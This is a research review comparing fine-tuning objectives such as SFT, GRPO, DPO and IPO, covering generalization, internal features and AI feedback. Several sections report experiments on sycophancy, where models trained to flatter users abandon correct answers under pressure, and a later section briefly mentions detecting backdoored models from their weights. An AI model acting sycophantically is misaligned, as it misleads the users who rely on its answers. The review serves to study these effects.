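Objectives might also affect what a model learns about tasks outside its training data. Models trained with reinforcement learning often generalize to such tasks, while models trained with SFT often copy their examples, which matches a widespread view of the two methods. In most comparisons, though, the SFT model imitated another model's text and the reinforcement learning model learned from its own answers, so both the loss and the training text differed.

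### The behavioral claim

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of how SFT and RLHF generalize, using summarization and instruction following. RLHF did better than SFT on inputs unlike the training data, especially when the difference was large, but its answers were much less varied.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models with SFT or PPO on a card game and a navigation task, then tested them under different rules. For example, face cards counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. PPO improved performance under the new rules, while SFT made it worse. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained models on math and tested them on other subjects.

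### Whose solutions did SFT imitate?

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this contrast depends on the SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside math, including science questions, planning and Chinese-language exams. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

The SFT datasets differed in size and in which model wrote the solutions. The solutions came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the finished GRPO model. The smaller datasets had one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all. The larger ones matched the number of right and wrong solutions that GRPO had trained on, about 138,000.

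| Writer of the SFT solutions | One per problem | Matched to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

In the matched datasets, changing the model that wrote the solutions moved the average score by 7 points, while changing the loss from GRPO to SFT on the GRPO model's solutions moved it by 0.1. The standard errors are about 0.4, so the effect of the solutions' source is clear, but the mixed dataset's lead of 0.6 over GRPO is not. These errors cover only the choice of test questions, because Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with other seeds. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 42.5 after GRPO, 42.1 after SFT on the GRPO model's solutions and 39.7 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's.

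The larger datasets helped even though 71% of their solutions had wrong final answers. Another model checked a sample of the wrong solutions and judged the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones left the average almost the same, at 43.4. Repeating a smaller dataset several times gave worse results, so extra training steps don't explain the gain.

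However, the best SFT models imitated a model already trained with GRPO. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that SFT could have produced the same result alone.

Part of the gap also seems to come from how the answers were formatted. With one solution per problem, the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably failing to give answers that the grader could read. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for 72% of this model's total gap with GRPO. On the other ten benchmarks, GRPO averages 44.7 and SFT averages 41.7.

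### Rare methods and a theorem

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger datasets to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, such as parity arguments and generating functions. The GRPO model's solutions covered 101 of these methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. When they removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers in which the trained model used rare methods fell from 108 to 40. These counts show that models reuse methods from their training data, but not how much the rare ones add to overall accuracy.

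They also prove a theorem about a one-layer attention model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own cue in the prompt. One answer dominates the SFT data, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally. The test prompts contain the cue for only one answer, which may be a rare one.

After one large training step, the reinforcement learning model's error is of order $1/K^3$, whichever answer the test requires. The SFT model does equally well if the required answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to its question. If that share was $1/K$ or less, the SFT model assigns the required answer a probability of at most one half. With $K=1000$, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%.

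The theorem explains why narrow data can hurt SFT, but its account of reinforcement learning is less realistic. The toy model starts with equal probability on every correct answer, so training reinforces them all equally. A pretrained model already gives some answers higher probability, so it samples them more often and reinforcement learning strengthens them more. This could make its answers less varied, as Kirk and colleagues observed. The link to dataset size is also weak, because sampling eight solutions instead of one makes a rare method more likely to appear but doesn't raise its expected share of the data.

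### Does SFT create more new features?

Shi, Han and colleagues, in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 math problems, using either GRPO, which rewarded a correct final answer, or SFT, which trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table shows accuracy in percent.

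| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

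GRPO beat SFT on every benchmark, but most of the gaps outside math were small. The largest was on CommonsenseQA, where SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.6% to 30.1%. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%, which is about what Qwen3-4B scored before training. Qwen3-4B probably had some commonsense knowledge but could not give its answers in the tested format. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score may likewise reflect a formatting problem more than lost knowledge.

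To compare features, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of the base, SFT and GRPO models together, so each feature $k$ has a decoder vector $d_k$ for all three. Their Model Attribution Score is one model's share of the total decoder norm:

$$\mathrm{MAS}_m(k)=\frac{\|d_k^{\,m}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\,\text{base}}\|_1+\|d_k^{\,\text{SFT}}\|_1+\|d_k^{\,\text{RL}}\|_1}$$

Here $m$ is one of the three models, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature with norms of 1 in the base model, 8 in the SFT model and 1 in the GRPO model has an SFT score of 8/10, or 0.8. A feature with equal norms in all three models has a score of 1/3 for each.

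Many features had high SFT scores, and far fewer had high GRPO scores. Separate crosscoders, each comparing a trained model with its starting model, showed the same contrast, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT adds many specialized features and discards old ones, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features.

The contrast recurs in three models, but the training loss may not be its cause. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than GRPO's and learned another model's way of reasoning. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which may resemble the solutions that the SFT model imitated. If so, features for that style would be active often and would look specific to SFT.

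The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty that can create false model-specific features. The penalty applies to both trained models, so it doesn't by itself explain why SFT has more of these features, but it may exaggerate the difference.

Shi and colleagues also compared five checkpoints from each run, using a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed much the same throughout training, while those for GRPO kept changing until near the end. But separate crosscoders can learn different features from similar activations. If GRPO creates few specific features, its top 50 will also be nearly tied in specificity, so small errors can reorder them.

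### Removing and amplifying the features

To find features that cause generalization, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model did not. For each feature, they computed the average difference in activation at the last token:

$$\mathrm{Score}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{G}}\big[f_k^{\text{RL}}(x)-f_k^{\text{base}}(x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of selected questions for one benchmark. The features kept were those that scored above 20% of the highest score on each of the five benchmarks outside math, which left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

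They then set these features to zero in the GRPO model and, separately, to a high value in the base model. The table shows the percentage of selected questions that changed from right to wrong after removal, or from wrong to right after amplification. The researchers had not used LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Benchmark | Correct by guessing | Qwen3-4B: removed | Amplified | Qwen2.5-7B: removed | Amplified |
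|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 46.2 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 43.9 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | 14.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25% | 24.5 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | 17.6 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 32.9 |

The features clearly affect the answers, but the choice of questions exaggerates their importance. The base model gets every selected question wrong and the GRPO model gets every one right, so amplifying features in the base model can only raise accuracy, and removing them from the GRPO model can only lower it. Making the base model guess at random would raise its accuracy on the LogiQA questions from 0 to 25%, about the same as the reported gains. Only 7 of the 14 gains from amplification are larger than guessing would give.

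Removing the features also left at least 54% of the GRPO model's answers correct on every benchmark, so they are not strictly necessary for generalization. Setting equally active random features to zero as a control, and counting changes over all questions, would give a fairer estimate of the removed features' effect.

Shi and colleagues describe the features as independent of the task, but all seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the features may only help a model pick an option in the expected format. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features, which helped a model put its answer in the required tag. Tests with free-form answers could distinguish this kind of formatting effect from a general reasoning ability.

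Amplifying the features can improve the base model's answers, so GRPO seems to strengthen features that the base model already had. It is still unclear whether SFT can strengthen the same features, because the selection used only questions on which GRPO had succeeded. Repeating the selection with questions that an SFT model got right would show how much the two sets of features overlap.

### Do changes in the MLP layers cause forgetting?

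Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, looked for the cause in the weights. They compared GRPO and SFT on the same model and math problems, using similar hyperparameters. GRPO gave small gains in math and did little damage elsewhere, while SFT gave larger gains and did more damage.

Both methods changed the query and key weights most, but SFT made larger updates overall and changed the MLPs in the middle layers more. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these MLP changes had damaged the model's knowledge, so they froze parts of the network during training. This improved results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but worsened them on other benchmarks. The larger MLP changes may therefore be a side effect of SFT's larger updates, not the cause of forgetting.

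### DPO and SFT in vision-language models

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with DPO using the same fixed answers for both. It studies vision-language models, which combine a language model with a vision encoder that turns images into vectors. Both methods started from the same trained model and used 20,000 preference pairs about images. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones.

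DPO averaged higher over 16 benchmarks, 63.9 to 62.3 with a 3-billion-parameter language model and 68.9 to 66.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Its lead was largest on tasks that require reading text in images or noticing visual details.

Song and colleagues then detached the vision encoders and fitted linear probes to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs. In one pair of models, the probe's accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after SFT. DPO encoders were also slightly better at identifying what each part of an image showed. A separate comparison gave similar results, with ImageNet accuracies of 53.9% after GRPO and 52.0% after SFT.

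One possible reason is that DPO's gradients were concentrated in the parts of an image relevant to the question, while SFT's were more scattered. In one example, both answers mention curtains on a window, but one describes them as floral and the other as white. DPO trains the model mostly on this difference, while SFT also trains it on phrases that require no visual information.

The style of the answers also had a large effect. When preferred answers were under 30 words, DPO's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and from 1.7 to 0.5 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues also made 80% of the training examples either longer than 100 words or marked with special reasoning tags, both unusual in the model's earlier training. The SFT model's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's stayed stable. SFT seems more vulnerable to unfamiliar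 styles because it imitates them directly.

These results are better evidence for an effect of the objective than most comparisons with reinforcement learning, because neither DPO nor SFT sampled new answers. They still don't fully isolate the effect of the loss. DPO received information about mistakes that SFT never saw, and SFT's learning rate was five times higher. DPO's advantage may also depend on the length of training. With the other settings unchanged, its average fell from 61.0 with 20,000 pairs to 54.7 with 150,000.

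### Does sampling explain more than the loss?

A short derivation in *S-GRPO* (2026) shows how closely the losses are related. Suppose GRPO trains on one supplied answer $y$ instead of a group of samples, uses the reward $r$ as the advantage and has no KL penalty. Ignoring clipping, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right]\approx-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{terms that do not affect training}$$

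The approximation holds while the weights are close to their old values. With a reward of 1, it equals the SFT loss. GRPO therefore differs from SFT mainly in where the answers come from and how it weights good and bad ones.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or SFT on a model's correct samples, helps to separate these two differences. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with GRPO on the same prompts:

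| GRPO's lead over | Problems like the training set | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 10.9 points [6.7 to 15.1] | 3.0 points [−2.5 to 8.5] |
| Rejection sampling in repeated rounds | 7.7 points [3.7 to 11.7] | 2.7 points [−2.2 to 7.3] |

GRPO was clearly better at the trained task, even when rejection sampling refreshed its answers between rounds. This could be because GRPO also uses wrong answers, or because it samples more often. On unfamiliar problems, the intervals for the difference between the methods include zero, so the comparison doesn't show that GRPO generalizes better when both methods learn from sampled answers.

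SFT can also generalize well from supplied answers. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on function calls in Qwen3 models of six sizes. SFT did best in 15 of 18 tests on the dataset used for training. In 54 tests on other datasets, GRPO was best in 29 and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point. SFT may have done so little harm because function calls leave little room for the style of whoever wrote the supplied answers.

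Research on forgetting also suggests that the source of the training text matters. Hou and colleagues cite *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting. They also describe on-policy distillation, a method similar to SFT that uses on-policy data for the same purpose. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT changes few weights when a model imitates its own correct answers, which suggests that the source of the text also affects how much training changes the model's internals.

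The source of the training text therefore seems to explain more of the gap in generalization between SFT and reinforcement learning than the loss does. Sampling during training may not be essential, because the SFT models that matched GRPO learned from a fixed set of solutions written by a model that started from the same weights. Generalization may depend on how close the text is to what the model would write itself. The comparison of DPO with SFT suggests that the loss can still affect how much a model learns from unfamiliar text.

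The models that Hou and colleagues trained could be used to test whether the internal differences have the same cause. A joint crosscoder could compare the base model, the GRPO model and two SFT models, one trained on the GRPO model's solutions and the other on Qwen3-14B's. If the many SFT-specific features appeared only in the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions, they would come from that text. If they appeared in both SFT models, even with matched learning rates and several seeds, they would be much better candidates for a fingerprint of the SFT loss.

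## What is known about IPO and about feedback from AI?

Researchers know much less about the internal effects of IPO and AI feedback than about those of SFT, DPO or online reinforcement learning. The only comparison of the internals of models trained with IPO and DPO appears to be a series of blog posts by one author. Studies of AI feedback mostly compare the quality of models' answers, and they often change the answers in the training data along with the labels.

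### A sycophancy experiment with IPO

JNK234's blog series studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* describes how JNK234 first made Qwen3-8B more sycophantic. The model wrote 3,236 flattering answers to users who were wrong about a fact, and JNK234 used SFT to train it to imitate those answers. JNK234 then trained this starting model with DPO, SimPO or IPO on the same 3,074 pairs of honest (preferred) and sycophantic (rejected) answers. For GRPO, JNK234 fitted a reward model to those pairs and let the language model write its own answers.

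A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged about 20,000 answers from each model. In the table, "answers abandoned" is the share of correct answers a model gave up after the user asked "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Overall sycophancy | Answers abandoned | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 25.6% | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Sycophantic starting model | 46.7% | 60.0% | 48.5% |
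| IPO | 28.1% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 26.4% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 17.6% | 10.4% | 55.8% |
| GRPO | 16.9% | 8.2% | 53.1% |

*Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* concludes that IPO changed the model's internals most and behaved worst. On overall sycophancy, though, IPO scored only 1.3 points worse than DPO, with one training run each. The accuracy gap is larger. The paper describes it as damage from IPO, but most of the damage was already present in the sycophantic starting model, where accuracy had fallen to 48.5%. DPO recovered much of that loss, while IPO lost another two points.

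The details of a method could also matter more than the choice between IPO and DPO. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, replacing GRPO's graded reward with a binary one raised sycophancy from 16.9% to 31.2%, which is higher than with IPO.

### What the probes found

The author fitted linear probes at each of the 36 layers to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to give a sycophantic answer. The author then applied the probes fitted on the starting model, unchanged, to the other models. If the probes still worked, the author took that as a sign that the starting model's representation of sycophancy had survived.

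*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* proposed that DPO preserves the representation because its reference model is the sycophantic model, whereas SimPO has no reference model. The author tested this idea with IPO, which also has a reference model. The probes transferred even less well to IPO than to SimPO, so the author instead attributed the difference to the shape of the loss, because only DPO's push fades at large gaps.

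The author later repeated the analysis on all the models together, and some of the results changed completely. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. The transfer figures are averages over layers.

| Measure | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's probe on DPO | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| Starting model's probe on SimPO | 0.429 | 0.676 |
| Starting model's probe on IPO | 0.365 | 0.538 |
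| IPO's own probe, best layer | 0.811 | 0.982 |
| New IPO probe after removing the main direction | 0.814 | 0.372 |

The three methods ranked in the same order in both analyses, which is modest evidence that DPO preserved more of the starting model's representation. But the first analysis suggested that IPO spreads sycophancy over many directions, while the second suggested that IPO concentrates it in one, so at most one of these patterns can be IPO's fingerprint.

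Another apparent fingerprint was that IPO's best probe was at layer 3, while the other models' best probes were between layers 17 and 22. But in *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a later version of the starting model, which had no IPO training, also had its best probe at layer 3. GRPO's profile was also unstable, with its own probes beating chance in 7 of 36 layers in one analysis and 32 in another.

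Another problem with the transfer test is that each model's labels came from its own answers, so a probe can fail because the model is now sycophantic on different prompts, even if its representations have not changed. Scoring every model against one shared set of labels would distinguish this from a change in representations. The author also found that the DPO model relearned sycophancy within 5 training steps, while the original Qwen3-8B needed more than 50. Repeating this test on the IPO model would help show whether IPO removed sycophancy more deeply than DPO did.

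### Was IPO's regularization as strong as DPO's?

The author set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both losses and used the same learning rate and number of epochs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses 0.1 for both on two of its models. But the same $\beta$ does not restrain the two losses equally. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target pushes harder on pairs of similar quality and limits learning from clear-cut ones.

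According to the blog, IPO overshot its target gap of 5 and reached 35. With $\beta=0.5$, the target was 1, the reported margin was 40 and the reported loss was 0.06. A gap of 40 would give a loss of $39^2$, or 1,521, so the reported margin can't be the gap that the loss uses.

The figures do fit together if the software computed the loss from the average gap per token but reported $\beta$ times the total gap. For answers of $n$ tokens, a model exactly on target would then show a margin of

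$$\beta\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{2\beta}=\frac{n}{2}$$

whatever the value of $\beta$. Margins reached 35, 40 and 33 in the runs with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which would correspond to answers of 66 to 80 tokens. This is a plausible length for the short factual answers in the series.

On this reading, IPO reached its target rather than overshooting it. That target allowed a total gap of about 350, compared with about 71 for DPO, whose reported margin was 7.1. IPO may therefore have changed the model's internals more simply because its target let it move the model much farther. The IPO run with $\beta=0.5$ had a total gap of about 80, close to DPO's, but the author ran the full evaluation and the probes only on the run with $\beta=0.1$. Probing the $\beta=0.5$ run would give a much fairer comparison.

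The learning rate may have been too high for IPO as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a rate of 0.0000005 in its IPO example, a fortieth of the blog's rate. It recommends IPO as a conservative choice for noisy labels, and the blog's author similarly suggests that IPO did badly because the sycophancy labels were so clear-cut. That explanation fits poorly with the theory, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO for cases in which one answer is always preferred.

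### Other comparisons of IPO and DPO

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral-7B models with DPO and IPO on about 63,000 preference pairs. After SFT, the DPO model scored 59.88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the IPO model scored 59.87%. Without SFT, they scored 63.1% and 62.4%, and both did poorly in dialogue. These results give no sign of a large behavioral difference, though a knowledge test is a weak way to detect one.

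In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared several losses on preference data from OLMo 3, starting from its SFT checkpoint. The starting model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 12.5% of the time when a user challenged it. The rate was 21.3% after more SFT on the preferred answers, 31.6% after DPO and 42.4% after IPO.

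The regularization was not matched here either, with $\beta$ at 5 for DPO and 0.1 for IPO. It is also unclear which method "IPO" refers to, because the paper cites a different method with the same abbreviation and one of its settings suggests a version with an added SFT term. 27% of the IPO model's replies to challenges contained no readable answer, compared with 6% for DPO. The reported rates exclude these replies, and that could account for much of the gap.

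Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, derive a more direct link between the losses and a model's internals. They study CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and matches them by similarity. If only the image encoder $\mathcal{I}$ is trained and the caption encoder $\mathcal{T}$ stays fixed, the gap in both losses is

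$$g=\frac{1}{t}\big(\mathcal{I}_\theta(x)-\mathcal{I}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^\top\big(\mathcal{T}(y_w)-\mathcal{T}(y_l)\big)$$

where $t$ is a temperature constant. The gap measures how far training has moved the image's vector toward the preferred caption and away from the rejected one. For a given image, DPO and IPO push in the same direction, but IPO aims for a fixed shift of $t/(2\beta)$, while DPO keeps pushing. IPO's fingerprint in this model would therefore be the size of the shift, not its direction. A language model has no such simple formula, but researchers could still check whether shifts in its activations are more uniform across pairs after IPO than after DPO.

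### From Constitutional AI to AI judges

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human labels of harmful answers with a written list of principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the method's two stages. In the first, the model revises its own answers to follow the principles and is then trained on the revisions with SFT. In the second, an AI evaluator chooses the better of two answers, and its choices are used to train either a reward model or the language model directly.

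In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators had no significant preference between them on summarization or helpful dialogue, but rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless.

More recent work often adds AI labels to human ones. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) puts AI labels on unlabeled pairs and reports a win rate of 87.8%, compared with 84.4% for ordinary DPO. Ultra-DPO used about 50% more computing time, and GPT-5.2 chose the winners, so part of the gain could come from extra training or from preferences that AI judges share.

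The sycophancy series also includes a version of Constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the sycophantic model's answers to follow seven principles. DPO training then used the rewrites as the preferred answers and the originals as the rejected ones. Sycophancy fell to 16.6%, compared with 26.8% for the earlier DPO model, which had the same training settings. The author attributes the improvement to the labels, but the answers had also changed. AI models had written the answers in the earlier pairs too, so those pairs were not a human baseline.

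The same rewrites were also used to compare SFT with DPO. SFT lowered sycophancy only to 34.8%. A probe trained on the starting model scored 0.738 on the SFT model and 0.701 on the DPO model, so both kept much of the old representation. A probe trained on the DPO model was strongest in the last layer, while one trained on the SFT model was strongest in the middle of the network. But DPO ran for 160 steps and SFT for 40, so the amount of training could explain these differences.

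### Many DPO models learned from AI feedback

The labels in UltraFeedback, one of the most common datasets in DPO research, came from GPT-4. Saeidi and colleagues used this dataset for all their preference training, and so did the study that compared the features of six methods. Blank and colleagues report that an AI judge also chose the preference pairs for Tulu 3 and for about half of OLMo 3's DPO data. For most of the rest of OLMo 3's data, the developers preferred answers from Qwen3-32B to answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, without judging the answers individually.

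Many models described as DPO models were therefore trained on AI feedback. If AI labels affect a model's internals, models trained on UltraFeedback with different losses could all share that effect, and comparing them would not reveal it. A researcher who compared a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback with a model trained with RLHF on human labels could mistake the effect of the labels for an effect of the DPO loss.

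It is uncertain how much AI and human labels differ. In *2D-DPO* (2024), five people checked each of 500 GPT-4 annotations, and a majority accepted more than 80% of them on every aspect and 99.4% on safety. But people checking an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves.

Labels can affect what a model learns even when the answers stay the same. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's, it gave in to 38% of challenges. When they reversed the labels, it gave in to 0.6%, although its accuracy on MMLU also fell from 58% to 39%. Reversing every label is an extreme case, since human and AI labelers would agree on many pairs.

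Kim and Choi (2026) tested a much subtler difference in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They ran GRPO in pairs that shared starting weights and prompts but used AI judges given different favorite animals. The trained model wrote only invented words or numbers, which the judges scored. In 17 of 46 usable settings, the model's own preference shifted detectably toward its judge's animal. The shifts were small, and detecting each one took at least 16 pairs of runs. They found no such transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a judge's effect on the model's preferences may depend on how closely the two models are related.

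### The missing experiment

To find out whether the source of the labels affects a model's internals, researchers would need people and an AI judge to label the same pairs of answers independently. They would then train the same starting model on each set of labels, with the same loss, settings and seeds. If the two sources agreed on 7,500 of 10,000 pairs, only the other 2,500 could make the models differ.

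People also disagree with one another, so the experiment needs two separate groups of human labelers. Rafailov and colleagues used a similar control when they checked GPT-4 as an evaluator of summaries. They had two people judge many of the same comparisons, so they could compare how often GPT-4 agreed with people with how often people agreed with each other.

| Models compared | What the difference measures |
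|---|---|
| Same labels, different seeds | Run-to-run noise |
| Two groups of human labelers | Noise and ordinary disagreement |
| Human and AI labels | Noise, disagreement and any effect of the source |
| Two unrelated AI judges | Whether any mark is specific to one judge |

To count as a mark of AI feedback, an internal difference between the human-label and AI-label models would have to be clearly larger than the differences in the first two rows. It should also point in a similar direction for both AI judges and recur with other prompts and base models. Four seeds per set of labels might be enough to detect a large difference, but Kim and Choi's results suggest that detecting a subtle one could take 16 or more.

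The researchers would also have to rule out simpler explanations. If the AI judge prefers longer answers, the mark may just be a learned preference for length, which human labelers with the same preference would also produce. Repeating the experiment on pairs of equally long answers would test this. AI labels also tend to be more consistent than human ones, which should enlarge DPO's updates. IPO's fixed target should limit that growth, so the researchers could train IPO on the same sets of labels and compare. A difference that appeared under DPO but mostly vanished under IPO would probably reflect the labels' consistency rather than the judge's preferences.

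## Should internal differences guide the choice of objective?

A developer choosing between objectives mostly cares about how the finished model will behave, and can measure much of that directly. If a DPO model and a GRPO model both answer 85% of test questions correctly, a difference in the rank of their weight updates matters only if it helps predict something the test didn't cover.

### When could internals add something?

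Internal measurements are most useful for failures that test prompts are unlikely to trigger. Backdoors are the clearest example, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't test for it, but classifiers have detected some backdoored models from their weights alone. Internal measurements can also show that training suppressed a behavior without removing the mechanism behind it, as when DPO made GPT-2 less toxic but left its toxic neurons in place. The developer then knows to check whether further fine-tuning brings the behavior back.

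Most of the internal differences researchers have reported have no known consequence. Two SFT runs with different seeds can have nearly perpendicular updates and still reach essentially the same solution. Direct tests also take less effort and are easier to interpret. For example, a developer can give a model a knowledge test to find out whether training damaged its general knowledge.

An experiment could settle how much internal measures add to behavioral ones. Researchers would train models with several objectives until they did equally well on the usual tests, record an internal measure for each model, and then look for failures on new tests. The internal measure would add something only if it predicted those failures better than a simple behavioral measure, such as the KL divergence from the starting model on unrelated prompts. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The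 closest evidence comes from a comparison of two ways of optimizing the same kind of reward.

### Similar accuracy from nearly perpendicular updates

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies (ES), which train a model without computing gradients. At each step, ES makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of copy $i$, and scores each copy on the task. It then moves the weights toward the noise that scored well:

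$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $Z_i$ is the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Hoy and colleagues used 30 copies and trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 200 prompts per task. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows accuracy after training on one task.

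| Model | Countdown | Math | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| ES, 100 steps | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| ES, 300 steps | 78.6% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% |

ES needed about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300.

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each. They also tested it on MMLU and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and content.

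| Measure | ES, after first task | GRPO, after first task | ES, after fourth task | GRPO, after fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of weight update | 87.3 | 1.00 | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights almost unchanged | 3.8% | 88.0% | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Stable rank of update | 1,100 | 60 | 1,078 | 103 |
| MMLU (77.5% before training) | 77.0% | 77.0% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval (79.7% before training) | 80.0% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

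The cosine between the two methods' updates was 0.0001 after the first task and 0.0003 after the fourth. Even so, accuracy did not collapse at any point Hoy and colleagues tested on the line between the two final models.

Their explanation is that most of the ES update is random movement in directions that don't affect the task. In such a direction, a copy's reward is unrelated to its noise, so each step adds a random amount. Over $T$ steps in a model with $d$ weights, the expected squared length of the movement is

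$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula predicts a length of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. The formula doesn't depend on the task or the reward, so the length of an ES update reflects the training settings and almost nothing of what the model learned. An idealized gradient method doesn't move in the unimportant directions, which is why GRPO's update is so much shorter.

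Random movement also helps explain the low cosine and the lack of a barrier, but it may not fully explain them. If ES had made the same useful change as GRPO and then added random movement, the cosine between their updates after the first task would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value is about a hundred times smaller. Either the two methods improved the model through mostly different changes, or most of GRPO's update was also irrelevant to the task.

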